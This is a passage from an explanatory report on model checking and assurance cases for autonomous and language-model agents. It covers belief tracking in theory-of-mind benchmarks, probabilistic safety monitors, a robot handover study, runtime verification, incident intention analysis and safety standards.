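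The table gives GPT-4o's share of correct answers on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA is about one person's actions in a household, FanToM is about conversations, and MuMa-ToM combines the two.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| With translated actions, not checked | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| With checked states (full system) | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
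| Humans | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

(The 45.3% averages over a different mix of questions, on which the full system scores 78.5%.)

Much of the apparent failure to reason about minds was thus due to poor record-keeping. Yi and colleagues also examined 40 of the errors that remained on the first two benchmarks. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 of them. In the other 27 it was right, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one of these, GPT-4o concludes that a woman was looking for crisps, even though she opens a microwave, sees some crisps and leaves them there.

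The gains depend on rules that people wrote in advance. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules for how actions change the world, its scores fell to 74.9%, 78.9% and 69.7%, below those for unchecked actions. *DEL-ToM* (2025) relies instead on a trained model that scores alternative accounts of who believes what. The method uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how each event changes what each agent considers possible.

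A tracker suits model checking because its entries are ordinary variables, like the stored beliefs of a BDI agent. But these entries are the beliefs an agent should have, given what it has seen and heard, and the language model still makes the decision. If the language model misreads the record, as in those 27 errors, a property about the tracker's beliefs can hold while the agent acts on a different belief. PDDL-MIND also follows one story at a time, whereas a model checker would have to cover every way the story could go.

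### How far formal checks of language-model agents have come

No published study appears to have checked a language-model agent's beliefs about other agents in a formal model. The closest work is *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026). In its design, the language model proposes an action, and a symbolic guard allows it only if a logical condition is true in an exact record of what each agent knows. In the paper's example, each agent starts with one secret, and two agents who call each other share all the secrets they have. If the condition for a call is that agent a doesn't yet know agent b's secret, the guard permits their first call and blocks a second.

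Nasiri and colleagues prove that a program can always decide such conditions in this setting if no knowledge operator is nested inside another. They also prove that the guard's decisions stay the same whatever probabilities an agent assigns to the possible histories, as long as none is zero, because knowing something means giving it probability 1. The guard is therefore unaffected by bad probability estimates, but it can't enforce a rule such as "go only if at least 90% sure". This work is purely theoretical so far. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work on negotiation that applies formal verification of multi-agent systems to language-model agents. That paper's software checks individual messages as they pass, which is faster but doesn't cover all possible runs.

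Probabilistic model checking is rare even for the behaviour of language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in these agents. Thirteen rely on temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, on a probabilistic model. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's earlier runs and uses it to warn of violations before they happen. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. The survey rates the certainty of this result as very low because it comes from one study in two narrow domains.

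Dantas and colleagues think probabilistic requirements are the right kind for language models, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. They list the shortage of work on such requirements among ten open problems. They think a feasible next step is to learn a Markov chain from an agent's records and then use PRISM to check, for example, that the probability of accessing data without authentication is below 0.01. They found no study that had checked PCTL properties of agents' plans in this way. Their collection omits work by Gross and colleagues, who checked PCTL properties of language models, but only on toy tasks.

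They are less hopeful about systems of several agents. The two multi-agent verification studies in their collection merge all the agents into a single automaton. Treating the agents as separate players with memory and private reasoning makes the problem undecidable in general, as with PETL. Checking beliefs would also take more than learning a chain from logs. Logs contain messages and actions, so somebody would still have to label each step with what the agent believed at the time.

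## What does a verified result add to the case that an agent is safe?

A model-checking result describes a model, but whoever decides whether a vehicle may use public roads has to judge the vehicle itself. An assurance case connects the result to the vehicle. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where the result fits in

Suppose the makers of vehicle A from the junction example claim that it goes in front of an assertive vehicle in at most 7% of encounters. PRISM's answer of 0.06 supports the claim, but only under several assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence:

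| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 20% of vehicles are assertive | Roadside counts |
| Yielding vehicles slow with probability 0.9 at each look, assertive ones with probability 0.3 | Recordings of drivers who meet A |
| A's sensors report correctly whether B slows | Sensor tests in rain and at night |
| A's program updates its belief and acts as the model does | Checking the program itself, as AJPF does |
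| PRISM computes the right number | A second tool, or a hand calculation |

The check shows what follows from these assumptions and how much evidence each one needs, but it cannot show that any of them is true. The computed probability is 0.3 times the share of assertive vehicles, so the claim holds as long as that share is below about 23%. The roadside counts only have to be precise enough to establish that the share is below that level.

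Uncertainty about a model's assumptions can easily contribute more to the estimated risk than the verified probability does. Suppose a check puts the probability of a crash at 0.001, but there is a 1% chance that the model is so wrong that a crash could be certain. The overall probability could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011. Improving the agent until the check returned 0.0001 would only lower this to about 0.0101. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) cites a proposal to keep the safety argument separate from a "confidence argument", which justifies how much to trust the safety argument.

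### Verifying choices and leaving beliefs to other evidence

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that the most crucial thing to verify is that an agent "never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe". Instead of checking that nothing bad ever happens (`G !bad`), they check that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (`G B(agent, !bad)`). They read the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is a weaker condition. An agent with no belief either way, such as a vehicle that has not looked yet, satisfies that reading but fails the formula.

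Their main reason is that nobody can verify the real world exhaustively. Any model of it contains simplifications, often buried where users cannot see them, and a guarantee that the vehicle will not crash depends on them all. The agent also often replaces a human operator, so a natural question is whether it would make the same decisions as a person with the same information. The method has four main steps:

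1. Work out from the agent's program which inputs it can receive.
2. Check the program against every combination of these inputs, however implausible.
3. Add any assumptions about the world as explicit logical statements, and derive further properties from them.
4. For several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by proof.

One example is a rescue robot. If it believes that it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them. If the program passes this check, and we assume that the robot recognises every person it reaches, then the robot will not knowingly abandon anyone it reaches. The assumption is explicit, and a sensor engineer can test it.

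This approach makes checking easier because it needs no detailed model of the world. It also helps assign responsibility. If vehicle A goes when its belief is 0.6 and crashes, its decision program is at fault. If it crashes after going at 0.92, which its rule allows, investigators can turn to the sensors and the figures behind the belief. Driving tests divide the problem similarly by testing eyesight separately.

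However, a verified agent can still cause harm by acting on a false belief, and Dennis and colleagues say their guarantees cover decisions, not external effects. In the earlier case where half of all vehicles were assertive, A obeyed its rule and its sensors worked, but it started with the false belief that 80% of vehicles yield. If an assurance case is divided into "decisions" and "sensors", nobody might be responsible for justifying that number.

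A joint property of behaviour and belief makes the 0.06 useful in the safety argument by linking it to A's beliefs. A never goes with a belief below 0.9, so the whole 0.06 comes from confident mistakes. A goes in 78% of encounters, so the people responsible for its beliefs must ensure that it is wrong in at most 9% of those to meet the 7% limit.

To check whether the belief is true, the model has to include some of the world again, along with the hidden assumptions that Dennis and colleagues wanted to avoid. But it only needs enough detail for that check. For this property, it can leave out braking distances and everything else that happens after A decides to go.

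### The robot handover study

Webster and colleagues tested a PRISM model against a simulation and physical experiments. Their robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person as part of assembling a table. It lets go if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. Together, these readings amount to a belief that the person is ready. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or at least 60% in a laboratory.

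| Method, in order of use | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM, assuming that each sensor reading is 95% reliable | Almost 100% |
| Simulation running the robot's real code, 100 runs | 80% |
| Experiments with ten volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Simulation after corrections, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM after corrections | 88.0% |

The first two results differed because the simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of runs, a possibility that the PRISM model left out. When the researchers tested the real robot's grip, it failed in only 3 of 100 attempts. The simulated grip was failing too often, so the researchers gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and motor limits.

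With the volunteers, there were 12 failures. The grip failed twice, the robot missed the person's pull seven times, and it lost track of the hand's position three times. Putting the measured sensor failure rates into PRISM still gave almost 100%. The model let the robot keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, and treated each one as an independent chance to get it right. But the seven missed pulls came from people who pulled gently, and reading the sensor again may not help if the person keeps pulling gently. The researchers therefore allowed each sensor one verdict per handover and added the grip failures. They also added a software crash that had occurred once in the 500 simulated runs and never with the volunteers. The success rate is then approximately

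(1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.031) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) = 0.880.

The robot therefore meets the 60% requirement but not the 95% one. The original PRISM model would have passed it on both.

The model's close agreement with the observed success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took most of the model's failure rates from the same 100 handovers. A result near 88% was therefore almost inevitable. Predicting the results for new volunteers would be a harder test. If the handovers are independent, 88 successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94%, so matching the observed rate to within 0.2 percentage points does little to establish the true rate.

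The study also checked two requirements that relate the robot's belief to the facts. One was that the robot hands over the object if the person is ready. In the experiments, where observers judged whether the person was ready, this held in 88 of 98 cases. In the simulation, it held in all 446 cases because the checking program used the robot's sensor readings to decide whether the person was ready. The program was therefore comparing the robot's action with the robot's belief, so it could not detect sensing failures.

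The other requirement was that if the person is not ready, the robot does not let go. None of the three methods tested it properly:

- The volunteers were ready every time.
- The simulation recorded 53 passes, but it also recorded 53 sensing failures (32 missed pulls and 21 wrong positions). The passes were therefore probably cases in which the person was ready and the sensors were wrong.
- PRISM returned a probability of 1, but in a model where the person always behaved correctly and the sensors never wrongly reported that the person was ready.

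Nobody therefore found out how often the robot would drop the object because it wrongly believed that the person was holding it. Comparing the methods could not reveal this danger because all of them left it out.

### Checking during operation

An assurance case can go out of date, for example if drivers become more assertive. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) describes an underwater vehicle that updates its own verification results as it searches for a valve and turns it. Before the mission, PRISM solves the model with the unknown probabilities left as symbols, which yields a formula like "0.3 times the share of assertive vehicles". During the mission, the vehicle only has to put new estimates into the formula.

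For ordinary events, the engineer starts with a range for the probability, p₀, and a range for how many observations that initial estimate is worth, n₀. If the event then happens k times in n observations, the new estimate is

(n₀ · p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n).

The lowest and highest values over both ranges form an interval. Suppose A's makers expect 10% to 20% of vehicles to be assertive, and treat this estimate as worth between 50 and 200 observations:

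| Evidence | Share of assertive vehicles | Probability that A goes in front of one |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 10% to 20% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 15 of the next 100 are assertive | 12% to 18% | 0.035 to 0.055 |
| 50 of the next 100 are assertive | 23% to 40% | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The interval widens when the data contradict the initial estimate, which gives a warning that the two disagree. But the data must come from all vehicles. A goes only in front of vehicles that have slowed, so if A learned B's type only when A went, it would count 7.7% of vehicles as assertive when the true share was 20%.

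Catastrophic failures are usually too rare to count, so the engineer instead states a degree of confidence θ that such a failure is impossible. After n uneventful steps in an unsafe state, the expected probability of a catastrophe at the next step is at most

((1 − θ)/θ) · (1/(n + 1)) · (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ.

With 1,000 uneventful steps, this is about 0.00004 if θ is 0.9 and about 0.0004 if θ is 0.5. The result depends heavily on θ, so θ needs its own evidence.

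The method might also reveal that a robot is wrong about its own state. For example, the vehicle might enter muddy water without its sensor detecting it. It would then keep searching at normal speed, never find the valve and never register poor visibility, so several estimates would conflict with the data at once. Zhao, Robu and colleagues describe this case but did not test it. They based their model on a real underwater project, but simulated all 50 missions using probabilities they chose.

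Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, use similar updates to choose what a robot does next. Their simulated vehicle cleans the chains that anchor floating wind turbines, and must keep the probability of serious damage to at most 5%. At one chain, eight plans initially met its requirements, but seven did after one failed attempt and five after a second. The vehicle changed its plan each time and succeeded on the third attempt. The method assumes that the robot's true state is observable, so it does not cover hidden facts about other agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that updates the assurance case itself when the software adapts.

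*Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) proposes building the full Markov chain before the agent starts work. A monitor then matches the agent's logs to the chain and recomputes the probability of success from the current point. In the earlier submarine example, the probability would rise from 0.81 to 0.9 once the submarine had found the pipeline, assuming it followed the best policy. The monitor is fast because it never rebuilds the chain, and building the chain is usually the slowest step. The paper describes the method but reports no measurements.

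Monitors for language-model agents also estimate probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns its Markov chain from enough runs to keep the error in its estimates below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the kind of mistake found in the first handover model, which treated related failures as independent. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.25%, but if they miss the same cases, it is 5%. The paper's method computes an upper bound on this probability that holds however the errors are related.

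### After an incident

If a car hits a pedestrian, investigators may want to know whether its program was steering towards the collision. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use an MDP of the scene to look for evidence. They mean "intention" in a narrow sense, as the outcome that the agent plans towards. For each state before the collision, a model checker computes three probabilities of a collision: P for the car's actual policy, and Pmin and Pmax for the policies that make one least and most likely. The analysis uses two quantities:

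- scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin
- intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

If the car could have kept the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or raised it to 0.9, and its policy made it 0.8, the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.875. When the scope averages at least 0.5 over the run-up to the collision, an average quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 counts as evidence against it. The researchers chose these thresholds for their case study.

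In the case study, a parked truck hides a pedestrian from the car and the road is slippery. The quotient was 0.73 but the scope only 0.18, because the car could do little to affect the outcome. The researchers then varied the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution, and averaged over these variants of the accident. They compared three driving policies:

| Policy | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope | Finding |
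|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method can separate policies that looked much the same in the original accident. But it cannot tell a car that is trying to hit the pedestrian from one that speeds up because it wrongly believes the pedestrian will step back. The two may act exactly alike, and would then get the same score. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe their findings as incomplete evidence, partly because the agent's beliefs are unknown. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the same kind of analysis as a way to help determine responsibility for unintended harm.

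A record of the car's beliefs could settle the question. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which a BDI agent makes the main decisions and another component stores the sensor readings, the agent's conclusions and the plans those conclusions triggered. An inspector could then find out why a robot in a nuclear waste store took one route instead of another.

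### Standards and regulators

Some standards allow this kind of evidence. For example, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the civil aviation software standard DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods, including model checking, to support certification.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronic systems, grades safety functions by how likely they are to fail when needed. As Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues explain, level 1 requires a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and level 2 requires one between 0.001 and 0.01. A model checker can compute this probability, but the engineer must count only the encounters in which the safety function is needed. Vehicle A needs the function only when vehicle B is assertive, and A then goes in front of B 30% of the time, which is too often for even level 1, the lowest level. Dividing the same failures by all encounters gives 6%, which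 would make the function appear to meet level 1.

Luckcuck and colleagues quote principles for the nuclear industry that they wrote earlier with representatives of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's civil nuclear regulator. Under these principles, a system's autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". This wording favours agents whose beliefs a checker can read, but the principles are not official guidance and do not commit the regulator to accepting a model-checking result.

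None of these documents sets a limit on false beliefs about other agents. A developer who wants a joint property to count as evidence of safety would have to connect it to a recognised hazard, such as a collision, and justify that connection in the assurance case.
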